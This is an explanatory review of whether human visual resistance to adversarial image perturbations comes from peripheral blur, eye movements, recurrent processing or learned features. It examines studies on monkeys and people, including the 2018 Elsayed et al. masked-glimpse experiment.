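A person who looks for longer also gets more recurrent processing, in which signals travel through feedback and sideways connections after the first pass from the eye to the higher visual areas. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection in the brain's object-recognition pathway is matched by at least one feedback or sideways connection.

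Brain recordings show roughly when object recognition happens. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that magnetic signals measured outside the head first revealed which object a person was viewing 79 ms after it appeared, and revealed it most clearly at 140 ms. The paper attributes the information available at around 100 ms mainly to the first forward pass, with a more complex phase starting at about 150 ms. The first saccade comes at about 285 ms. By then, the brain has usually completed most of the processing needed to recognize an object in plain view, and recurrent processing has been running for more than 100 ms.

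Experimenters can use this order to separate eye movements from recurrent processing. A picture that disappears after 150 ms leaves no time for a saccade, but recurrent processing can continue. To interrupt recurrent processing as well, they show a backward mask, a pattern that appears straight after the picture. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compared an early mask with a late one to isolate the recurrent part.

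A mask does not completely remove recurrent processing. Feedback can act on the area immediately below within about 10 ms, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, people saw pictures in very fast streams. With shorter viewing times, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, but information about object category peaked later. The paper takes this delay as a sign that recurrent processing was making up for the poor input. The brief, masked pictures used by Elsayed and colleagues therefore ruled out saccades but only limited recurrent processing, and their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

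Extra time also lets the brain accumulate evidence. Nerve cells respond a little differently each time, so a longer look averages out some of their noise. But an adversarial perturbation is part of the picture and stays the same from one moment to the next, so it doesn't average out when someone stares at one point. Staring for five seconds gives a better estimate of the whole picture, including the perturbation, and might even make a faint perturbation easier to see. The perturbation's effect can cancel out only if it changes from one moment to the next, and new fixations might cause it to change.

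### One perturbation, many views

An attacker designs the pixel changes for one particular pixel grid and one set of model weights. When a person's gaze moves, the image falls on different cones, different patches of cortex process it, and other parts of it become sharp. A pattern that favoured "gibbon" in one fixation may not favour any particular label in the next. People still recognise the panda in both, since they have had a lifetime of practice at recognising things from different positions and distances.

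Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that people learn to classify "a long stream of such frames", while a network learns to label single still pictures. Luo, Boix and colleagues had already proposed in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) that a new crop of a picture weakens the perturbation much more than it weakens the evidence for the object.

Experiments on networks support part of this. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that ordinary perturbations often stop working after a slight change of view. Their attack overcomes this by searching for a perturbation that works on average across random shifts, rotations, and changes of size and brightness. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each tested in 1,000 random views, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time. They also printed a plastic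 turtle that the network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

One perturbation can work across many views, but Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. For virtual objects that had to fool the network from any side, the average change in colour, by their measure, was about 100 times as large as for the flat pictures. Such perturbations may also look meaningful to people. Elsayed and colleagues mention a picture of a cat that was altered so that a network would label it a computer from many views. The altered picture had features that look computer-like to a person.

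In its most convincing form, the argument requires only that eye movements force an attacker towards larger or more meaningful changes, even if an attack on a person remains possible. At some point, people would no longer say that the picture looks the same.

### The averaging calculation

A simple model shows how much protection several looks could give. The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights are also its gradient. The fast gradient sign method causes the largest possible shift in such a score, which is

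ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where g₁ to gₙ are the weights of the n pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this result. It is also a good approximation for small perturbations of real networks, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that predictions of this kind closely matched experiments.

Now suppose that a person looks T times and averages the T scores. (Some artificial models that take several glimpses do average them, while others keep a map of what they have seen, as Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, describe.) Each fixation has its own gradient with respect to the pixels on the screen, because the same pixel can matter more or less, or push the other way, depending on where the person is looking. The largest shift in the average score is

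ε × the sum over all pixels of |the pixel's gradient, averaged over the T fixations|

The averaging happens before the absolute value, so a pixel that pushes the score up in one fixation and down in another partly cancels itself out. Here is an example with four pixels and two fixations:

| Gradient | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
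| Second fixation | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 8 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | 6 |

With ε = 8, an attacker can shift the score of either fixation by 64 but the average by only 48, and must know about both fixations to reach 48. An attacker who knows about only the first will raise pixels 1 and 3 and lower pixels 2 and 4. This shifts the first score by 64 and the second by 0, so the average moves by 32.

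If the gradients are unrelated and of similar size, the largest shift shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the number of fixations. At three fixations a second, a person makes 15 in five seconds, which weakens the attack by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. (The slightly slower rate that Cronin and colleagues measured gives 14 fixations and a factor of 3.7.) An attack tuned to only one of the 15 fixations has its full effect on that one and almost none on the others, so its effect on the average is about 15 times smaller. If all the gradients are identical, looking longer does not weaken the attack.

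Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result for networks that perform several tasks on the same picture, such as labelling objects and estimating depth. Applying this result to fixations is an analogy. They limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, but the square root also holds for a per-pixel limit if the gradient values follow a bell curve centred on zero.

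Their formula also covers gradients that are partly alike. If every pair of fixations has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the attack becomes weaker by a factor of

√( T / (1 + (T − 1) × r) )

| Correlation between fixations | Reduction after 15 fixations | Reduction with unlimited fixations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
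| 1 | none | none |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of looking again. At a correlation of 0.5, the first few looks provide nearly all the protection that repeated looks can give.

The ideal factor of 3.9 is too small to explain human resistance by itself. In *Saccader* (2019), a perturbation of ε = 2 reduced a standard ImageNet network's accuracy from 77% to zero. If human vision were equally fragile in a single look, averaging 15 unrelated looks would only raise the perturbation needed for the same collapse to about ε = 8. But people can read digits altered by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is ε = 64.

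The timing of recognition also counts against the idea that averaging over fixations is the main protection. If it were, people should be about as easy to fool as a network until their first saccade, and then get steadily better over the next few seconds. But the brain can identify most objects in plain view well before the first saccade. Although Elsayed and colleagues did find an effect in very brief glimpses, someone who glances at the adversarial panda does not seem to see a gibbon for the first quarter of a second.

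### How different the looks really are

Nobody has the gradients of a human brain, so the correlation between fixations is unknown, but there are several reasons to think it is well above zero.

Moving the gaze can change how a picture and its perturbation are seen because the eye sees most sharply wherever it is looking. A visual system that treated every position in the same way would gain nothing from moving its gaze, because the picture and the perturbation would move together. In a small picture of 224 or 256 pixels, however, peripheral vision can resolve nearly all the black-and-white detail, so one fixation misses little that another would pick up. People also have less reason to look around a small picture, since an average saccade of 4.6° would carry the gaze from one side of a 4° picture to beyond the other. The argument from eye movements is therefore most plausible for large pictures,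 as is the argument from blur.

The gradients from different fixations cannot be completely unrelated, because to recognise a panda each time, the brain has to respond to some of the same things, such as the dark patches around the eyes. Averaging leaves this shared part of the gradient intact, and an attacker can still aim at it. But the attacker would then probably have to change what makes the animal look like a panda, and people have a better chance of noticing that.

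Successive fixations also influence one another. Stewart and colleagues describe an illusion in which a rotating pattern in the periphery makes a still pattern seem to jump after the saccade. If a perturbation can bias the peripheral view before a saccade, some of that bias may carry over into the next fixation instead of cancelling out.

Finally, people probably do not give every look the same weight. In one of the experiments that Beatson and colleagues review, people watched a swinging pendulum and then matched its lightness from memory. They looked at its most informative parts throughout, but the regions they looked at last predicted their answers. Unequal weights reduce the benefit of averaging. If the latest of 15 unrelated looks counts for half and the other 14 share the rest equally, the attack becomes weaker by a factor of only 1.9. The true figure for photographs could be higher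 or lower, since matching a shade of grey is quite different from recognising an animal.

### The conflict with the argument from blur

The main objection is that saccades bring the fovea to the perturbation. Peripheral blur can hide fine pixel changes only until a person looks directly at them. People move their gaze to the most informative parts of a picture, usually the object, and Luo and colleagues found that a perturbation does far more damage on the object than on the background.

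*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) gives an example in which a model's answer depended on where it fixated. The model, FALcon, processes a picture from a series of fixation points. It correctly classified a picture containing an adversarial dark spot when the fixation points lay along the object's body, so that it processed the important features before the spot, but it was wrong when they started on either side of the spot.

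If the blur in the four-pixel example is so strong that the first fixation takes in only pixels 1 and 2, and the second only pixels 3 and 4, the gradients become 3, −2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, −3, −2. Their absolute values add up to 5 for each fixation instead of 8, so blur has made each look harder to attack. But the absolute values of the average gradient also add up to 5. The second look adds no protection, because no pixel affects both fixations and the attacker can tune each half of the picture separately.

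The benefits of blur and averaging therefore do not simply multiply. Averaging helps when the response to the same pixels differs between looks, and strong blur leaves fewer pixels that affect the response in more than one look. Real peripheral blur is much milder than in this example and removes only fine detail, so the looks still share the coarser detail.

A defender of the argument from eye movements can reply that the benefit comes from combining views, not from hiding detail. The fovea can land on the perturbation, as long as the perturbation pushes in a different direction at each fixation while the object pushes in the same one. In the original four-pixel example, both fixations include every pixel, and the attack still loses a quarter of its strength.

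This reply holds up, but the two arguments then lead to opposite predictions about people who are free to look around. If blur protects them, exploring a large picture should make them easier to fool than holding their gaze still, at least when much of the perturbation lies away from the first fixation. Exploring should instead make them harder to fool if combining views protects them, even when the whole picture is sharp from the start. A fair test would need equal viewing time for people who explore and people who hold their gaze still, because extra recurrent processing could otherwise produce the difference.

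## The argument that human resistance lies elsewhere or is overstated

Human resistance to adversarial images could come mainly from what people learn and how the brain processes an image, rather than from the eye. People may also seem more resistant than they are because nobody knows how to attack a brain properly. Both explanations can be true, since people could be more resistant than an ordinary network and still have weaknesses that no attacker has found.

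### What people learn and how they process it

Veerabadran and colleagues name four differences that could explain why perturbations sway people so much less than networks. The list, which they don't claim is complete, includes neither the blurred periphery nor eye movements, although their introduction mentions the loss of acuity as one way human vision differs from a network.

One proposed explanation for human resistance is training data. Millions of labelled photographs are a poor substitute for the visual experience of growing up, so a network probably gets a distorted sample of which patterns go with which objects. In two studies, networks trained on more pictures resisted attacks better. People also use vision for many purposes, whereas the networks under attack only name objects. Mao and colleagues' result about averaged gradients originally concerned this difference. A standard network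 represents a scene's three-dimensional structure only implicitly, if at all, and there is evidence that networks become more robust when they separate objects from the background, represent depth or encode each object on its own. Most of these networks also have no recurrent processing, and adding feedback or sideways connections to a network has improved its resistance.

All this evidence comes from networks. It shows that each change can add some resistance, but not that it explains human resistance. Shah and Raj's argument about blurred training pictures has the same weakness. Recurrent processing is the easiest of the four to test on people, because an experimenter can interrupt it with a backward mask. An experimenter cannot replace a person's childhood visual experience with labelled photographs to test the effect of training.

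Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more specific account in 2019. As Veerabadran and colleagues summarise it, adversarial examples exist because networks exploit features that predict the label without being causally connected to it. Suppose that photographs of cats tend to contain a certain faint texture. A network trained only to label images correctly will use the texture if it helps, and an attacker can add the texture to a picture of a dog to make the network label it a cat. On this account, the network is responding to a real regularity that people hardly use.

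Unlike the eye-based explanations, this account predicts that a perturbation made of features people rely on should fool them whatever their eyes do, because it attributes their resistance to relying on different features.

### The attacker's handicap

The case that human resistance is overstated starts from the missing gradients, which force an attacker to work with a stand-in for the brain.

Recent simulations suggest that this handicap is large. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, fitted networks to recordings from monkeys and used them to steer the activity of chosen neurons with small changes to pictures. The attacks worked, but less precisely than the networks had predicted. To see how much the fitting contributed to the shortfall, they replaced the monkey with a simulated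 one, whose neurons were units from the same network they used for the attack. Even when they fitted the network to these simulated neurons with as much data as ImageNet contains, far more than a recording session could provide, the attack was five times less precise than the fitted network predicted. So even an attacker with the right kind of network loses a lot of precision without the actual weights.

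The results also depend on which network stands in for the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used existing brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. They fitted 14 ordinary networks to the activity of areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, and all the networks predicted it about equally well. They then computed perturbations that, according to a pilot test, were too faint for people to notice. A perturbation that pushed one fitted network's prediction to an extreme usually had little effect on the other networks' predictions. The networks make similar predictions for unaltered photographs but different ones for small changes to them, so most of the networks must be wrong about how those changes would alter the brain's response.

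Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred better to other networks, once they were large enough to matter. They also changed the pictures in ways that make sense to a person. For example, perturbations aimed at the face area made things look more or less like faces. But McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the altered pictures to anyone in a scanner, so these predictions about the brain still need to be tested.

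There is also a theoretical reason to expect that adversarial images exist for people. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with a very large number of inputs will have adversarial examples if it sometimes fails on ordinary variation, such as random noise. People sometimes fail on such variation. The argument doesn't imply that the same pictures fool people and networks.

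### Attacks designed for primate vision

Researchers have attacked primate vision with perturbations of very different sizes. The main studies limited the total squared change to a picture, whereas ε limits the change to each pixel, so their attacks could alter some parts strongly and leave others alone. The perturbations are easiest to compare by their typical change (the root mean square) on the scale from 0 to 255. An attack at ε = 8 that shifts every value by the full amount has a typical change of 8.

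Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, worked with face-selective neurons in two monkeys. They fitted a network to 22 of these neurons and used it to alter photographs of human faces until the predicted responses matched those to monkey faces. The typical change ranged from 14, which was barely perceptible, to 28. At the largest size, a classifier that identified species from the recorded neural activity labeled 19% of the altered human faces as monkeys, while human participants labeled 64% of them as monkeys. Perturbations computed jointly on 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the neurons or the people.

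Fooling people half the time took a typical change in pixel values of 27 for a human face and 23 for a monkey face, while 1.4 and 2.1 were enough for the networks. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a difference of more than 100 times, but they measured squared change, and the ratio in plain pixel values is between 11 and 19. Yuan and colleagues add that the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it is much easier to optimise an attack on a network.

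These results are weaker evidence than they appear. For turning monkey faces into human ones, or noise into faces, the best method was to blend in a real human face, so it isn't surprising that people see one. Only the change from human to monkey needed the fitted network. Veerabadran and colleagues also object that the changes were not subtle, so participants could have guessed how other people would answer.

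Guo and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, with a typical change between 0.7 and 6.6. At the smallest size, people correctly judged whether two pictures shown in a row were identical only 51% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The team used recordings from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. To compare these sites with a network's units, they divided each site's or unit's change in response by how much its response normally varies between pictures.

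By this measure, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. One site normally responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, and a typical change of 1.6 made it respond to dogs as strongly as to gauges. With a change of 6.6, sites fired 310 times a second on average to pictures they normally responded to weakly, compared with 216 for the kind that normally drew their strongest response. The altered pictures mostly did not look like that kind.

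Guo and colleagues suggest that either primates are not robust at recognising objects, or the brain corrects the errors of single neurons at a later stage or across the whole population. In their comment on the study, Ben Lonnqvist, Harshitha Machiraju and Herzog see no paradox. If the monkey still recognised the dog, as they assume, the brain must read an object's category from many neurons together, so no single neuron has to be stable. But the monkey only had to keep its gaze still, so nobody knows what it recognised. Their reply is also weaker against the comparison with networks, because networks combine many units too. Units in the adversarially trained networks were slightly steadier than the monkey's neurons, yet such networks still get many attacked pictures wrong. Either the brain combines its neurons better than these networks combine their units, or monkeys and people are less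 robust than they seem.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of nine kinds of animal using an ordinary network and three adversarially trained versions of it, then asked 119 online participants which of the nine they had seen. Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on their answers, even at a typical change of 20. Perturbations of the same size from the best adversarially trained network stopped people from choosing the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The 90% and 60% figures are corrected for inattentive answers. Blending in a real picture of the target animal, with the same size of change, had no effect.

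To compare people with networks more fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested the same pictures on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The attacker then had no access to the gradients of either the people or the network being tested. Disrupting people to the same degree as the network took a perturbation about twice as large. The true difference could be smaller, because a transfer attack works more easily on a network so similar to the original than on a human brain.

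Perturbations made with the ordinary network, by contrast, badly disrupted its near-twin but barely affected people. Missing gradients therefore cannot fully explain human resistance, because the attacker lacked the near-twin's gradients too. The results fit the account based on features much better. Adversarial training makes it hard for a network to rely on faint patterns, so an attack on such a network has to change features closer to those that people use.

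### Whether these perturbations are still small

A typical change of 20 is ten times the size of the perturbations used to train the best of Gaziv and colleagues' networks. Guo and colleagues cite a demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues that, above a typical change of about 13, people can be fooled without any model, by pasting the target object into the picture. Lee and DiCarlo co-wrote both Guo and colleagues' paper and the 2023 study on people, which uses changes well above 13.

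Two unrelated ImageNet photographs differ by about 85 in typical change. Squared change adds up over the picture, so a limit of 20 is enough to replace (20/85)², or about 5%, of the picture completely. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is a square of roughly 50 pixels, large enough for a small dog's face. Blending is a poor control for this kind of local replacement because it spreads the change thinly over the whole picture.

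Pasting doesn't explain everything. A dog's face in the corner would leave the original frog in view, but people mostly stopped reporting the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues also estimate that random changes of the same total size leave human recognition intact. The experiment therefore supports the limited conclusion that changes harmless when random or made by an ordinary network can make people see one animal as another when a better-chosen network guides them. It does not show that changes too faint to notice can do this.

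### What the eye could have contributed

The eye-based arguments predict different things depending on how large the pictures were, how long people saw them and whether they could look around.

| Study | Viewers | Picture width and viewing time | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Two monkeys | 4°, 100 ms | Held near a point |
| Yuan and colleagues | People online | 1 to 1.5 seconds | Free |
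| Guo and colleagues | One monkey | 8°, 100 ms | Held near a point |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | People online | About 6°, 200 ms | Drawn to the centre by a button |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2025 | Three monkeys | 8°, 100 or 180 ms | Held near a point |

For the eye-based arguments, the most important result may be the attack that failed in 2023. A 224-pixel picture that spans 6° has no detail finer than about 19 cycles per degree. With the older acuity constants, someone looking at its middle can resolve 24 cycles per degree at the side edges and 19 in the corners, so almost none of the black-and-white detail was lost. The picture also disappeared after 200 ms, before the average first saccade. Peripheral blur and eye movements can't have given these people much protection, and yet the ordinary network's perturbations hardly affected them. Most of their resistance must have come from the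 brain. (This assumes that the online participants looked at the button and sat at a normal distance from the screen.)

Brain imaging also suggests that the eye passes adversarial perturbations on to the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a study by Han and colleagues, who found that early visual cortex represents these perturbations differently from random noise.

This objection does not rule out the version of the argument from blur in which blurred input from the eye shapes what the visual system learns, because that version predicts resistance even when a person sees an image sharply in a single glance.

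In follow-up tests of the attack that succeeded, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 ms, and the effect barely changed. People can make one or two saccades in 800 ms. Those in the study by Yuan and colleagues had time for roughly three to five fixations, and the altered faces still fooled them. If combining fixations were a strong defence, some protection should have appeared by then. This is not a severe test, since people have little reason to look around a picture 6° wide. It is even less informative about recurrent processing, because no mask followed the picture, so the brain could keep processing it after it disappeared.

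These perturbations are fairly large and change what the picture seems to show. A defender of the argument from eye movements could say that its most convincing form requires only that attackers be forced into such changes. But people in the 2023 experiment saw the pictures in a single fixation, so something other than eye movements forced the attack to change meaningful features in order to work.

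The monkey experiments of 2025 came closer to imitating a moving gaze. Gaziv and colleagues cut eight pieces out of each of 12 photographs and gave each piece its own perturbation. They showed the pieces one after another for 180 ms each, as if the monkey were looking around the scene, though its gaze stayed on one point. The perturbations shifted the chosen neurons' responses by an average of 2.9 times their normal spread, close to the 3.2 for pictures shown in random order.

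Averaging over several pictures can even help an attacker who tailors the attack to each one. The unwanted effects on other neurons varied from picture to picture and partly cancelled out, while the intended effect stayed the same. In these experiments, averaging over five to ten pictures nearly doubled the attack's precision.

This still differs from a person exploring a perturbed photograph. The eight pieces did not overlap, so no pixel mattered in more than one look and the attacker could tune each look separately, as in the example of strong blur with four pixels. A real eye also sees the area around the point it is fixating, so the same pixels matter in several fixations and one perturbation has to work for all of them. The network did predict that a single perturbation added unchanged to many different pictures would have no net effect, but that isn't the same situation either, because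 a perturbation on a photograph moves with the photograph when the gaze shifts.

### Robust networks that do not categorise like people

Reznik and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks don't perceive images much as people do, even if they share people's weaknesses. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks strongly disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

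The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other people matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50% because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so whenever one matched a person, the other did not. The more informative result is that no network matched people much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorised the way one of the networks does, that network matched about 86% of their choices.

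Firmer evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

This does not contradict the 2023 result. Adversarial training only makes a network's answers stable close to real photographs, and it does not fix the borders between categories elsewhere. A network can therefore be sensitive to many of the same changes to a photograph of a frog as people are, yet classify a strange object halfway between a lion and a race car differently. A perturbation computed on such a network will therefore miss some human weak spots. Reznik and colleagues mention Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because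 it is so hard to target one individual. Their pictures targeted networks and never a particular person, so they cannot tell whether he was right.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) found a similar gap with ordinary pictures. They used neural recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they calculated which combination of neural responses best separated the two. This gave each picture a score between "clearly a car" and "clearly a chair". They calculated scores in the same way from the units of artificial neural networks, then compared them with the monkeys' scores picture by picture.

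After correction for noise, the two monkeys' scores correlated at 0.57. The monkeys' scores correlated with those of ordinary networks at 0.29 and with those of adversarially trained networks at 0.27. So a network can be as sensitive to small changes as a monkey's neurons, as in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, without sorting pictures the same way.

Qian and colleagues also found no improvement in networks trained on much larger collections of pictures. This counts against the idea that ordinary networks mainly lack data, but less strongly against the version Veerabadran and colleagues defend, because more photographs are not the same as richer experience.

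### Networks trained to match monkey cortex

Another way to look for the source of human resistance is to train a network to imitate recordings from the visual cortex while it learns to label pictures. If resistance comes from how the brain represents objects, some of it should carry over to the network. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) report in *Monkey upload* that Dapello and colleagues did this in 2022 with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, and that their network became harder to fool with adversarial attacks and behaved more like people. Earlier experiments with recordings from the primary visual cortex also found benefits, but random data with similar statistics worked about as well, so those networks may not have learned anything specific from the brain.

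Jain and colleagues matched three stages of a small network to recordings from three areas of monkey cortex at once: the primary visual cortex, an intermediate area called V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. They tested the network on 19 kinds of ordinary damage to pictures, such as fog, frost and low contrast, but not on adversarial attacks. With the best of three ways of matching, it did reliably better than an otherwise identical network on four of the 19. The advantage shrank when the recordings were shuffled and paired with the wrong pictures, which suggests that their content mattered. The gain is modest, and the network labels only about 45% of undamaged pictures correctly.

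They also suspect that the primary visual cortex is a poor target for networks to imitate because its responses vary with slight changes in fixation. If so, part of the brain's stability across eye movements must arise at later stages, and a network that imitates those stages might gain some of that stability without eye movements.

The network that Dapello and colleagues trained on recordings from monkeys' visual cortex became more resistant to adversarial attacks without a blurred periphery or several fixations. This favours an explanation in the brain. But the monkeys had had blurred peripheral vision all their lives, so the recordings could already have reflected any effect of that blur on the visual cortex.

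## What people see in a brief masked glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues accounted for both peripheral blur and eye movements in their 2018 experiment. They allowed for the blur when they computed their perturbations, and they showed each picture too briefly for anyone to look around it. People then made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on control pictures. This is weak evidence that blur and eye movements normally protect people, because the design also cut short the brain's recurrent processing, and even then the effect was small.

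### Ten networks attacked together

To make perturbations that might carry over to people, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks together, drawn from six published designs.

Many ImageNet categories, such as Chesapeake Bay retriever, are too narrow for most people, so the experiment used six broad categories in three pairs: cats and dogs ("pets"), spiders and snakes ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). To get a network's probability for "dog", Elsayed and colleagues added up its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

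They then combined the ten networks by averaging their log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability for "dog" divided by the probability against it. If they had averaged plain probabilities, a network that gave "cat" a probability near one would have had hardly any influence on the next step of the attack, because a small change to the picture barely moves a "dog" probability that is close to zero. With log-odds, the networks that still classify the picture as a cat count as much as those that already classify it as a dog.

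The attack changed pixel values in repeated steps of 2, much like projected gradient descent. For the main condition, Elsayed and colleagues kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks.

### The retinal blur layer

Elsayed and colleagues placed a retinal layer, code that blurs the picture roughly as the eye would, in front of each network. They had trained five of the ten networks with this layer in place. The study's preprint, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), describes the calculation.

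The layer first computes the eccentricity of every point in the picture, for a viewer who looks at the middle:

θ = arctan( distance from the middle of the picture / viewing distance )

The pictures were 15.24 cm wide and the viewers sat 61 cm away, so θ is 7.1° at the side edge. Next comes the target resolution, the smallest separation at which the eye could still tell two points apart:

r = the smaller of α × θ and β

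Elsayed and colleagues based this step on Van Essen and Anderson's measurements of macaque vision, but the preprint does not give the values of α and the ceiling β. If α were 0.01, a round number used here for illustration, r at the side edge would be 0.071°.

The layer then converts this angle into a distance on the screen, with a small correction because the edges of a flat screen are further away and slanted to the line of sight. In the example it comes to 0.77 mm. The pictures were 256 pixels wide, which makes each pixel 0.6 mm, so r is about 1.3 pixels. (The preprint's formula leaves the viewing distance out of this conversion. That may just be a slip in the write-up, but the same slip in the code would make the blur about 1.6 times as coarse, unless the choice of α made up for it.)

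Two points that the eye can only just separate are half a cycle apart, so the cutoff frequency is

f = 1 / (2r)

At the side edge of the picture, r is 1.3 pixels, so the cutoff is one cycle per 2.6 pixels. The finest pattern a pixel grid can show has one cycle per 2 pixels, which is beyond that cutoff. Halfway to the edge, r is only about 0.64 pixels, and the cutoff is finer than any pattern in the picture.

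The layer makes copies of the whole picture, each filtered with a different cutoff, so that it can apply a different blur at every point. For each output pixel, it mixes the copies whose cutoffs are closest to the target for that point. The filter reduces contrast gradually, and a pattern exactly at the cutoff keeps 37% of its contrast. In the example, the finest pattern in the picture keeps about 19% at the side edge and two thirds halfway out.

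The layer computes weighted sums of pixel values, with weights that depend only on each pixel's position. It was designed this way so that an attack can compute gradients through it. Where the blur is strong, neighbouring pixels have almost the same effect on the networks, so the attack tends to change them in the same direction. The perturbation therefore becomes coarser towards the edges of the image, where the eye would miss finer detail.

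### A picture for 63 milliseconds

The 38 participants sat in a dimly lit room. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in 2023, they came from the research team's own institute but had no part in its projects. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen for 500 to 1,000 ms, and participants had to look at its centre. The picture then appeared for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed as a backward mask, for 20 ms each. Participants had a little over two seconds after the mask to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

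Elsayed and colleagues kept the glimpse short for two reasons. First, people who have plenty of time classify almost every picture correctly, so a slight bias towards the wrong answer may not change any answers. After a brief glimpse people are less sure, and the same bias can change their answer. Second, the brief display and the mask limit recurrent processing, which should make the brain behave more like a standard neural network.

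Each session covered one pair of categories. Participants completed between 140 and 950 trials each, after practice with long displays and feedback. In the published reviews of Elsayed and colleagues' paper, one reviewer wondered whether people might press the wrong button, since the buttons' meanings changed between sessions. The final version mentions labels next to the buttons. Any such mistakes would be about equally common for every kind of picture, so they could hide an effect but would be unlikely to produce a false one.

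### Why there were four kinds of picture

The unperturbed pictures show how well people do in a glimpse. Elsayed and colleagues reduced the pictures' contrast so that all pixel values lay between 40 and 215, which left room to add or subtract up to 40 without leaving the range of 0 to 255. They also removed pictures whose colour or brightness gave away the answer, such as pets on large green lawns, which were nearly always dogs.

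Elsayed and colleagues perturbed each adversarial picture towards the other category of its pair, so that the networks would be more likely to classify a cat as a dog, for example. They used ε = 32, four times the usual 8, and people could see the perturbation. They wanted it to be large enough that it might work on people, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the object correctly.

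People might do worse on these pictures simply because the perturbation makes the images messier. The flipped pictures test this by using the same perturbation upside down. The amount and texture of the change stay the same, but its details no longer line up with the cat. Two networks that were not used in the attack put at most 1.5% of the flipped versions in the wrong category, compared with 57% to 89% of the upright versions.

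Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the flipped control leaves another explanation open. An attack might concentrate its changes on the parts of the image that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the face. Flipping the changes upside down could move them onto the background, such as a carpet. People would then make more errors with the upright changes because they obscure useful detail, even if nothing about them looks like a dog.

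In the "false" condition, participants saw something that belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of ε = 40 towards "cat" or "dog", and still had to choose between the two. This largely rules out the possibility that perturbations only hide parts of the image, because hiding part of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog". Half of the perturbations were towards each category, so a preference for one button could not produce an effect either. If the perturbation did not affect people's choices, they would choose its target 50% of the time.

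This condition also addresses another reviewer's suspicion that the effect arose because cats and dogs look alike in a short glimpse. That resemblance could explain people's errors, but not why their answers about a picture of an aeroplane change with the perturbation.

### How far the perturbations moved people

In the false condition, people chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups, and each difference from chance was statistically reliable. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage.

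When the right answer was available, people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The preprint counts how many participants followed this pattern:

| Group | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on flipped pictures | Attack success on two unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87%, 89% |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85%, 87% |
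| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57%, 74% |

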